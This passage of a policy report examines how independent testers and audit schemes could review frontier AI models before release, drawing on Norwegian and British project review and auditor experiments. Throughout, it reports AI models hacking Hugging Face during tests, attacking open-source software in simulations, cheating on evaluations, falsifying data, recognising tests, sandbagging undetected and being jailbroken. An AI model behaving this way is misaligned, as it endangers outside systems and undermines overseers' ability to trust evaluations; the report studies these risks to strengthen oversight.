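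The Act's definition of real-world testing weakens that argument. The Act defines it as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. OpenAI presumably did not intend its models to hack Hugging Face, so an accidental escape fits the definition poorly.

The Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research, people familiar with the case told Bloomberg. This would be easier to argue for a model already on the market than for one that no customer had ever used, because the exemption covers only the period before a model is put on the market. Lawmakers and lawyers quoted by MLex have asked whether the EU should change the law to cover models still in testing.

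The exemption can also be too narrow. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that academics who publish a model alongside a paper, for instance on Hugging Face, may fall under the Act even though their purpose is scientific. So a university group that shares a fairly harmless model could have legal duties, while a company privately testing a much more dangerous one might have none. The exemption depends on whether a model is on the market, which was a reasonable guide to danger when a model could harm outsiders only after release.

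### The argument over a formal licence

Several critics of the June withdrawal want the government to have more formal power over releases. Days before the Commerce Department's letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessment showed "unacceptable risks". He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic repeated the point in its statement, asking for a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

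Supporters of compulsory rules argue mainly that companies choose risks that the public bears. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS writes that a voluntary system leaves national security to "the judgment and goodwill of a few companies". Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the executive order outlines a workable system but should have been compulsory. Conner wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with published reasons, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule him.

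The administration says it avoids licences because heavy regulation would slow American companies down. The geopolitical forecasting firm Stratfor warns in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that restrictions like those of June could hand Chinese developers a victory. The delays, 12 days for GPT-5.6 and just under three weeks for Fable 5, were probably too short to change the race with China. Uncertainty could do more damage, since a foreign hospital that lost its AI model overnight might choose a supplier whose service Washington can't cut off. A licence with published rules and deadlines might reduce that uncertainty.

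Sacks worries instead about regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to suit themselves. OpenAI can afford lawyers to handle a licence application, while a start-up with 20 employees may not be able to. A revenue threshold like California's would exempt most small companies, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

There is also a constitutional objection, because American courts are very suspicious of rules that require official permission to publish. Critics quoted in Out of Control's *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* call the export controls "a prior restraint on expression justified by speculative risk". Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether the numbers that make up a model count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licence anyway. When courts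 have allowed such permits, as with films, they have insisted on a quick decision and prompt review by a judge.

Other objections concern how the government acted in June. Heath's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) had already warned that the executive order relied on broad discretion and bypassed ordinary rule-making. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the withdrawal the worst version of a licensing regime, because it was arbitrary and came after release. Conner imagines officials letting the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election while denying it to the Democrats. These are good reasons to prefer a statute to an improvised system, but they don't show that a statute would be better than no licence at all. A president who wanted to punish a company could also abuse a formal licence, though he would have to give reasons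 that a judge could examine.

Norway's reviewers cannot refuse a project, although most people in this debate assume that a compulsory review must come with that power. A similar law for AI would make a developer wait for an independent report and then let the developer decide whether to release the model. This would avoid some of the constitutional difficulty and most of the scope for favouritism. However, it would leave the final choice to a company that profits from the release, whereas in Norway politicians who answer to voters decide.

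A licensing system would need a standard for refusing a licence, and in June the government and Anthropic had not agreed on one. Anthropic argued that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible, so developers could release almost nothing if the government withdrew every model with a narrow weakness. Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to find.

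By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first question because weaker models could do the same. A regulator could use the same four questions. But the companies drafting the scale also sell AI models or access to them, so it would be unwise to let them decide what score should keep a model off the market.

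## What outside testers can establish before an AI model is released

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model up to then, on 3 September 2026, after several outside organisations had tested it. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, describes this testing in enough detail to compare it with a front-end review.

### The examination of GPT-6 Astra

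OpenAI's own staff made the first assessment, concluding over the summer that Astra might reach the level of hacking ability that the company's safety policy calls Critical. A model at this level can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. It had also paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after other OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face.

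The outside testers each took one part of the problem.

| Tester | Question | Access | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government | Does Astra attack systems outside its task, or sabotage safety research? | Simulated tasks, with Astra's written reasoning visible | Attacks in 60 of 499 runs of one test; no sabotage |
| Apollo Research, which tests models for deception | Does Astra deceive people or sabotage their work? | Three days, two of them with Astra's reasoning visible | False data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test |
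| SecureBio, a non-profit | Could Astra help someone make a biological weapon, and would its safeguards prevent this? | Versions with and without safeguards | Record score on virology questions; safeguards refused 83% of the requests they should have refused |
| Irregular, a security company | Can Astra find and exploit software flaws? | Test systems cut off from the internet | Solved 86 of 226 tasks, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol |
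| Four private teams | Can users get round the safeguards? | Feedback on which safeguard blocked each attempt | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one |

The most worrying result came from AISI, whose researchers asked Astra to solve difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where someone seemed to have left the internet connected by accident. In 12 per cent of runs, Astra went beyond the exercise and attacked open-source software, for example by trying to get malicious code accepted into a project. When the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 0.4 per cent of runs (2 of 500).

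OpenAI tested whether Astra would attack systems outside its task, and the model made no such attempts in that test. AISI found the problem by using a different scenario. This is a good argument for outside testing even when the developer is honest and competent.

Irregular found less than OpenAI did, and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a well-protected browser, using up to 64 helper agents and no expert guidance. After 29 hours it could break into a version that lacked some protections, and after another 12 hours, the official release. A reviewer who had only Irregular's results might have concluded that Astra was below the Critical level. A capability test shows the least that a model can do, and a tester with less time or computing power will usually find less.

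Most of the changes OpenAI describes came from its own work. In internal searches, it found new jailbreaks that helped users write attack code, and it added protections against them. It also limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities and added monitoring that can stop a task.

When OpenAI released Astra, AISI was still studying whether the model attacked only because it had recognised that it was in a simulation. On 28 September, more than three weeks after the release, AISI reported that Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

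### From test results to the risk of harm

An outside reviewer of a Norwegian road project produces a separate cost estimate, which researchers can later compare with the final cost, as Odeck and colleagues did. AI testers mostly report what a model can do, how it behaved in a sample of tasks and how well its safeguards held. Someone then has to infer from these results how likely the model is to cause serious harm.

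Even measuring an ability can be difficult. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR sets a model more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested the same way. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating.

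| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can measure |

METR (2026) considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, partly because other test scores shared by OpenAI suggested the model was not far ahead of its competitors. The conclusion may well be right, but METR was relying on the developer's figures, much as HS2's reviewers relied on HS2 Ltd's.

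A refusal rate is just as hard to interpret. In SecureBio's tests, 17 per cent of the requests that Astra's safeguards should have refused got through. Suppose that each request has the same 17 per cent chance, independently of the others. An attacker who needs only one answer and tries ten requests will probably get it:

1 − 0.83^10 ≈ 84%

An attacker who needs help with ten separate steps, and gives up at the first refusal, will almost never succeed:

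0.17^10 ≈ 0.000002%

OpenAI's reasoning is closer to the second calculation, because it expects that someone building a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help. But real attackers don't give up after one refusal, and a wording that works once will often work again. Testers can't tell from the refusal rate which calculation is more accurate.

Rare behaviour is hard to measure because it takes so many runs. OpenAI took 54,218 programming tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, had Astra continue them in a simulation, and used an automated monitor to grade the results. The monitor flagged 34 serious violations, such as deleting stored data without asking, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It flagged nothing in the worst category, in which an action is part of a larger plan that goes against the user's wishes. When a test finds no cases in n independent runs, one can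 be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n:

3 / 54,218 ≈ 0.006%, or 1 in 18,000

If customers gave Astra 10 million tasks a day, this would still allow about 550 such cases daily. To show that the rate was below one in a million, OpenAI would need 3 million runs without a single case, and a monitor that never missed one.

This simulation is still the part of the system card most like a cost estimate. It forecasts how often Astra will misbehave in OpenAI's own programming work, and the company can later check that forecast against the actual rate. Outside testers could make a competing forecast only if the developer gave them similar records.

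### Time and access

Outside testers of AI models often get about a week, while a Norwegian QA2 takes two to five months. Many AI developers, however, don't disclose how long testers get. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen used an AI model to collect the figures published up to April 2026 and checked some of them by hand. The table shows several of these figures, along with Apollo's test of Astra.

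| Model | Release | Tester | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days |

Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 working days is appropriate for testing most large-scale risks. GPT-5 came closest, with METR getting access four weeks before release. British gate reviews also last only days, but their reviewers mostly interview people, whereas AI testers have to run experiments and sometimes design new ones. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop.

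Testers also need more access than ordinary customers have, partly because refusals can hide what a model knows. On one of OpenAI's own biology tests, Astra scored 63 per cent, or 90 per cent if refusals counted as correct answers. OpenAI treats 80 per cent as a warning sign, so whether Astra reached that level depends on how it would have answered the questions it refused. Testers can find out by using a version of the model that doesn't refuse. OpenAI gave SecureBio such a version of Astra and gave METR one of GPT-5.6 Sol.

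Developers can also refuse access altogether. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

METR has tried a longer review that isn't tied to a release. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR spent a month assessing the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. The four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models. In its June progress report, METR (2026) calls periodic reviews of a whole company a much more promising way to address this risk than assessing one model at its public release.

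### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently if it recognises a test, unlike the rock under a planned tunnel, which is the same whether or not a geologist drills into it. Newer models show more signs of recognising tests. Apollo examined the reasoning that Astra wrote out before answering and found that 41 per cent of samples mentioned that this might be an evaluation, compared with 28 per cent for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At Astra's highest setting, the share was 51 per cent. Transformer points out that the true rate may be higher, because Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models did. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, showed still more signs of test awareness, according to its system card.

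This makes good results hard to trust. In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000, a rate about 200 times lower. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, given its awareness of tests and the short time available.

OpenAI tried to allow for the problem in its simulation of employees' tasks. When it left out every task where either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had 57 per cent fewer serious violations than GPT-5.6 Sol. This check is sensible, but it would miss any task where a model suspected a test without mentioning it.

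Bad results are uncertain too. If Astra attacks only targets it correctly identifies as simulated, AISI's findings are weak evidence of what it would do to real ones. But AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before exceeding their instructions.

More realistic tests would help, but they can do real damage. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, August 2026) describes AISI's review of 122 test runs with seven models that had internet access and no filters against hacking. AISI found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs, including an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI later tested Astra in a simulation, which was safe because it involved no real systems, but Astra sometimes noticed inaccuracies in the simulation.

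METR had foreseen part of this problem in June. It was somewhat reassured by GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating, because OpenAI had noticed and reported similar misbehaviour and would probably notice something worse. METR wrote that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. METR's point is that a clean result counts in a model's favour only as far as the tester is able to catch problems. It says a traditional pre-release evaluation can't check that ability without deep access to the company's internal systems.

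A model could also do poor work on purpose. AISI looked for cases of Astra sabotaging safety research and found none. But OpenAI notes that when a model does badly at such research, its actions alone may not show whether it was trying.

In OpenAI's own tests, Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitors detecting it. Researchers had told it to do this, so the result doesn't show that it would do so unprompted. But because Astra has this ability, a low score alone can't prove that it lacks a dangerous skill.

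### Decisions after the tests

Tests can stop a release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's safety standard (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to release it in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that in internal tests the model had shown more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

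The decision is better evidence than any published policy that a developer will sometimes give up a release for safety. OpenAI probably lost less than it might have, since GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. OpenAI also ran the tests, set the standard and made the decision, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether the company would have done the same if a competitor had been ahead.

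AI companies have made different release decisions after similar findings from outside testers. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement in simulated attacks that take many steps. Later that month, AISI found that GPT-5.5 could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, the two models seemed about equally capable of carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, while OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 to the public and relied on safeguards to block dangerous uses. AISI's measurements of ability weren't enough to show which company was right, because that depended on how well OpenAI's safeguards would hold.

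Outsiders have changed what a company offers the public, though in one prominent case only after the release. The jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found in June led to the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and to a new classifier. Another outside review covered the developer's safety report rather than the release. Claude Opus 4.6 had been available since 5 February 2026 when METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether the model might sabotage people's work. It first reviewed a version dated 11 February, then a revised version that it received on 3 March. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revised version.

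Outside testers may also need the developer's permission to publish. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of this review, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on confidential information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

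## How reviewers are chosen, paid and rotated

In Norway, the Ministry of Finance chooses the reviewers, so a roads agency has much less power over them than OpenAI had over METR. In Britain, NISTA chooses them.

### Norway's panel of consultants

About every four years, Norway's Ministry of Finance invites consultants to bid for contracts to carry out QA1 and QA2. Most bid in groups, which might combine project managers with economists. In 2023 eight groups bid and seven won, according to the award notice, Finansdepartementet's *Quality assurance of concept studies and preliminary projects* (2023). The expertise of the people who would lead the reviews counted for 40 per cent of a bid's score, understanding of the work for 35 per cent and price for 25 per cent. The contracts are worth NOK 400 million in total and run for two years, with an option to extend them for two more, until September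 2027.

Almost every bidder won, but a group's score determines its share of the work. The top group gets 19 per cent, worth NOK 76 million, and the seventh gets 10 per cent, worth NOK 40 million. The notice lists no criterion for the accuracy of a group's earlier cost estimates, even though Norway has collected data on reviewed projects for more than two decades.

The Ministry of Finance also decides which group reviews which project, according to the annex to the contracts, Finansdepartementet's *Bilag til Rammeavtale om kvalitetssikring av konseptvalgutredninger og forprosjekt*. For unusually complex projects, it can hold a smaller competition among the seven groups. The ministry responsible for the project pays for the review at the hourly rates from the tender, which don't depend on what the consultants conclude. The defence ministry therefore pays for the review of its new ships but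 can't choose a consultant known for being lenient.

Agencies still have some influence over their reviewers. Before its yearly meeting with each group, the Ministry of Finance asks the ministries and agencies involved to fill in a form assessing the group's work. This is a sensible way to find out about late or careless reports, but it also gives consultants a reason not to annoy the agencies they review.

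### Conflicts of interest in a small market

The previous contract, Finansdepartementet's *Rammeavtale om kvalitetssikring av konseptvalgutredninger og forprosjekt for store statlige investeringsprosjekter* (2019), has strict rules on conflicts of interest. Finansdepartementet's *Informasjonsmøte om anskaffelsen* (2023), a set of slides for bidders, repeats the main ones. A firm can't review a project it has worked on in any role other than outside reviewer, though the contract makes an exception for minor contributions to large packages of projects. If a review gives a firm unpublished information about the state's negotiating position, the firm has to stay out of the bidding for that work. The ministry can cancel the contract of a firm that breaks these rules.

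These rules mostly apply project by project, so a firm can review one road and help the same agency plan another. Bakke and colleagues found that review firms increasingly wrote agencies' concept appraisals, because agencies doubted that they could meet the scheme's demands themselves. No firm had reviewed its own appraisal. But appraisals can pay far better than reviews. The one for the new rescue helicopters cost NOK 40 million, while the average review report cost about NOK 1.5 million. The journalists also heard of a firm that lost a competition to write an appraisal and then got the job of reviewing the winner's. It criticised the appraisal heavily, perhaps fairly, but the agency had good reason to doubt the criticism.

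The tender covers the firms and their review leaders, but a review can depend on an expert whom a firm hires later. When the Norwegian Coastal Administration studied whether to raise a sunken submarine containing mercury, the review firm Dovre rejected the salvage plan, relying on a four-page assessment by an expert from a new one-man company. Dovre wouldn't give journalists his CV, and nobody they asked in the subsea industry knew him.

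The contracts also let the ministry place researchers from NTNU's Concept programme on the review team for one review per group each year. This is probably what NTNU means when it says its researchers take part in quality assurance.

The panel has changed slowly.

| Contract round | Groups | Lead firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 4 | Dovre, Holte, Metier, Terramar |
| 2004 | 5 | Det Norske Veritas joined |
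| 2019 | 7 | Dovre, Holte, Metier, Atkins, Concreto, Marstrand, Ernst & Young |
| 2023 | 7 | The same seven |

Three of the original four firms still lead groups 23 years later, although some have changed partners. The current list in NTNU's *The quality assurance scheme* has Systra Norge in place of Atkins. Dovre and Metier also wrote some of the scheme's early guidelines. Their long experience is useful, but regular competition has brought in few outsiders.

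### Britain's pool of reviewers

The UK draws its reviewers from a pool of individuals rather than a panel of firms. For each gate review, NISTA puts together a team with the right skills, and the reviewers tell the official in charge about possible conflicts of interest. The team gets a copy of the previous team's report. After the review, the project's owner gives feedback on the reviewers that forms part of their accreditation, so they have the same reason as Norwegian reviewers to stay on good terms with the people they review.

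The most detailed figures on the UK reviewer pool are from 2010, when the National Audit Office counted 628 people accredited to review high-risk projects. Just over three-quarters were civil servants, but they had worked only 51 per cent of the reviewer days in 2008–09. Civil servants were scarcest among team leaders, since only 38 could lead these reviews, compared with 119 consultants.

The auditors blamed weak incentives. Departments did not treat reviewing as a core part of a senior official's career, and had little reason to lend people to other departments. Of the 222 civil servants who took part in reviews that year, 60 per cent came from five organisations. An official from another department has no stake in the project, but may be reluctant to criticise a colleague who could review the official's own project next year.

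From April 2008, departments also had to pay for the consultants on review teams. The National Audit Office recommended funding reviews independently of the project. Charging the department is better than charging the project team, but it still gives the department a small reason to want fewer reviews.

### Four practices called rotation

"Rotation" can mean several things. Re-tendering a panel gives new firms a chance to join. Changing the firm on a project brings in reviewers with no earlier conclusions to defend. Changing the individual reviewers stops them from becoming too friendly with the project team. Random assignment prevents anyone from choosing a reviewer for their likely answer.

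| Practice | Norway | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Re-tendering the panel | About every four years | No panel of firms |
| Changing the firm on a project | Not required | No fixed firm to change |
| Changing the individuals | Not required; the ministry must approve a new review leader | NISTA puts together a team for each review |
| Random assignment | No; the ministry allocates work within fixed shares | No; NISTA selects people for their skills |

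In Norway, a firm that recommended a new road in QA1 can also review its budget in QA2. The firm will know the project well, but may find it awkward to report that its first estimate was far too low. The Ministry of Finance allocates the work, so it could give a project it dislikes to a firm known for being strict. Nothing suggests that the ministry does this, but drawing lots within the fixed shares would prevent it.

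No published study appears to isolate the effect of any of these practices in either country. The studies of Norwegian roads before and after 2000 test the whole scheme. Researchers could compare projects that had the same firm for QA1 and QA2 with projects that had different firms. However, only 57 of the 237 projects in Hanssen's figures had been through both reviews, which may be too few to show a difference.

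### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Much stronger evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested a new way of choosing and paying pollution auditors (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to have regular audits. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions could lose the client.

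The researchers took 473 factories and randomly put about half of them under a new system for two years:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Other engineers returned to some of the factories and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. Repeat measurements put the true share at 59 per cent. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The factories they audited cut pollution modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest factories.

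Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than better auditors.

We can't tell from the experiment how much random assignment would have achieved by itself, because the researchers changed several things at once. The repeat checks were probably essential, since an auditor with a guaranteed fee could still save time by making up the readings. The old system was also unusually bad, and reviewers who are already mostly honest would have less room to improve.

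### What financial auditors lose when they rotate

In Gujarat, a new auditor could measure a chimney's emissions without knowing much about the factory's history. Financial auditors need to know a company well, so forcing companies to change auditors can make audits worse for a while. Long before the European Union adopted a similar rule, Italy required listed companies to change audit firm after nine years. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that new auditors there worked longer hours in their first year, but that the accounts were of lower quality during the new auditor's first three years than later on.

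But *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2016) found a benefit from rotation in the same country, Italy. Auditors there could serve up to three three-year terms, and they were stricter in the last term, when they no longer had to worry about reappointment.

Both studies suggest that audits were best towards the end of the nine years, although the researchers had to judge quality from patterns in the accounts, which is less reliable than counting proven errors. The studies differ on the reason: auditors may have known the company better by then, or they may have felt freer to criticise it. A single long term would make sense under either explanation, because auditors would have time to learn about the company and would not be seeking reappointment.

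### Why AI testers depend on developers

The same few organisations do much of the outside testing of frontier models. A developer that dislikes a tester's report can usually replace it or give it less access next time. Even a tester that takes no money from developers is vulnerable to this, because it needs access to do its work. Anthropic, for example, refused AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1.

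Developers control access during an investigation too. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating how its models had hacked Hugging Face. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly see the relevant infrastructure data, and that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

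People also move between developers and the organisations that check them. Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, used to work on policy at OpenAI. In January 2026 he launched AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for independent safety audits, according to Kahn (2026), *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. Excluding former employees would make audits worse, because they know where a company's weak points are likely to be. But a tester has a reason to be lenient if they hope for a job at the developer, or harsh if they own shares in a competitor.

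### The independence rules proposed in 2026

To guard against such conflicts, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors keep registers of their conflicts of interest and that people who move between auditors and developers observe a cooling-off period. The proposals also cover auditors who sell other services to a developer or depend on it for much of their revenue, and experts who own shares in a developer.

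Charnock and colleagues want testers to work inside companies with the same access as employees who do similar work. METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026, when a staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting such assessments. Anthropic's Dario Amodei described his company as "unilaterally committing", but it can also withdraw that commitment without anyone else's agreement.

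Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing the terms of access and independence in advance, and say that a developer that refuses a request for information should give the tester a specific reason. They oppose making a tester's pay depend on its findings, but consider it impractical to exclude everyone with ties to the industry. They point out that rotating testers would reduce continuity.

That drawback could be serious. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit, and the most basic takes a few weeks to a few months. At the second-highest level, a lead auditor works with the company for several years, brings in specialists as needed and can examine anything that causes concern. Replacing the lead auditor every year would make such an audit impossible. But an auditor who works beside a company's engineers for years may become reluctant to embarrass them.

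These safeguards would help, but they do less to address the basic problem in Gujarat, which was that the factory picked its own auditor. Illinois's audit law has the same weakness because it requires developers to "retain a third party" themselves.

### A panel for frontier AI

A workable scheme could combine Norway's panel with Gujarat's methods of payment and checking.

A public body would hold a tender every four years to select a review panel of perhaps seven groups. A cybersecurity company could bid together with a biology non-profit, as project managers and economists do in Norway. The body would give weight to how often each group had missed problems that later tests or incidents revealed, which Norway does not do.

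**Payment.** Developers would pay a levy into a central fund, and the fund would pay a fixed fee for each review. Suppose the panel carried out 20 reviews a year at $2 million each, and the developers had a combined revenue of $50 billion:

$40 million / $50 billion = 0.08%

Even if reviews cost ten times as much, the levy would be less than 1 per cent of revenue.

**Assignment.** The body would draw lots among the groups with the right skills and no conflict of interest. If two of the seven lacked the skills and two others had recently worked for the developer, only three would remain, but the developer couldn't choose among them. The draw would also protect developers from a hostile government. Norway's Ministry of Finance has a fairly clear interest in honest estimates, but a government that is in a dispute with one AI company and buys from another can't be trusted to pick reviewers for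 either.

**Length of service.** The group drawn would stay with the developer for three years and could not serve another term straight away, so it would be free to criticise the developer without worrying about reappointment. Its successor would start six months before it left, to learn the company's systems from people who already knew them.

**Repeat checks.** A second group would repeat a random sample of the tests with the same access. AI models behave differently from one run to the next, so honest testers will get slightly different results. In AISI's test, for example, GPT-6 Astra attacked outside systems in 12 per cent of about 500 runs. If a second team ran the same test another 500 times, its result would fall between about 8 and 16 per cent 19 times out of 20:

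12% ± 1.96 × √(2 × 0.12 × 0.88 / 500) ≈ 12% ± 4 percentage points

A tester who reported 2 per cent would have to explain that figure. The check works less well for judgements, such as whether a company's safeguards are good enough, because two careful groups could reasonably disagree.

**Conflicts of interest.** As in Norway, a group could not review safeguards it had helped build. Its reviewers would have to sell any shares in AI developers, including competitors of the one under review. They would also have to wait a year between working for a developer and reviewing it, in either order. Experts the group hired would have to follow the same rules and publish their qualifications.

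The developer would have to agree to the terms of access before the review group was drawn, so that it couldn't give a strict group less time than a lenient one.

The main obstacle is the shortage of qualified AI testers. Norway began with four groups of reviewers in 2000 and had seven by 2019. Steady work probably helped, as the groups received 119 assignments between September 2019 and March 2023. A levy could give AI testers a similarly reliable income. Drawing lots would achieve little while there are only two or three groups to choose from, but central payment and repeat checks could start with the existing testers.

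## When an AI deployment should be reviewed and who could stop it

Independent review is of little use if it happens after a model has done harm, or if nobody has to act on the findings. Norway's rules settle both points for public projects, but a scheme for AI would need its own rules on when to review a deployment and who could stop it.

### Norway's two questions applied to AI

QA1 deals with whether to build something and what to build. Both questions apply almost unchanged to a government agency that wants to use AI. If a welfare agency wants a model to decide benefit claims, it should first compare that option with hiring more staff, buying simpler software, or having the model draft decisions for an official to check.

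A private developer spends its own money, so the state has no obvious reason to judge whether a new chatbot is worth building. An early review should cover only risks to other people. For example, a company planning a model that is very good at finding software flaws could sell it to everyone or only to organisations that defend computer systems. It could also choose not to train the model to write attacks. Reviewers would compare the risks of these options and check how the company plans to test and guard the model.

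In QA2, outside reviewers assess whether the evidence supports going ahead. For an AI model, that evidence would be the test results, the safeguards and the plan for monitoring the model after release.

The early review would be rougher than a QA1, because before training a model, developers can't say precisely what it will be able to do. South Korea has a similar problem with publicly funded research. According to Asia Economy, a Korean newspaper, the government will review research projects of 100 billion won or more in stages instead of deciding on them with a single study, and will settle the total cost as the technology and design mature. Early approval of an AI model could work the same way, with limits on what the developer may do before the next review.

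### Five possible gates

| Gate | What reviewers could examine | What they could still prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | Purpose, forecasts, security and test plans | Theft of a badly guarded model; unsafe tests | Nobody knows what the model will be able to do |
| Before internal use | The trained model, in sealed tests | Misuse by staff; harm by AI agents inside the company | Testing and use are hard to separate |
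| Before release to selected customers | Safeguards, and the customers' own controls | Harm through those customers | The company may have used the model for months |
| Before general release | Evidence from the first customers | Misuse by the public | As above, with more money at stake |
| After a major update | Changes since the last review | Harm from new abilities | Someone has to decide what counts as major |

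Most safety testing has concentrated on public release. But an AI model can cause harm before then, unlike cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who use them. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains how. Thieves could steal an unreleased model, or an employee could misuse it. An AI agent could also pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. A review just before public release would come too late to prevent any of this.

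*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, describes weeks or months of internal use before release as normal for the most advanced models. Anthropic, for example, had a version of Mythos in internal use from 24 February 2026, according to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, and announced the model only in April.

Even a gate before internal use would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's models broke out during a test. Reviewers could have helped only by checking the test environment beforehand. This is a good reason to have a gate before training, when a company can still change how it will contain the model. METR adds that training is hard to undo. A company can withdraw a model from customers, but someone may still steal it as long as the company keeps it.

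Support for earlier checks is fairly broad. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, recommends testing models for scheming, or covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend, before staff use them. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, that models at its Critical level would need extra safeguards during development, even if it never released them (*Indicator Internal Deployments*, 2025). The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, defines catastrophic risk to include risks from a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The Frontier Act*, 2026).

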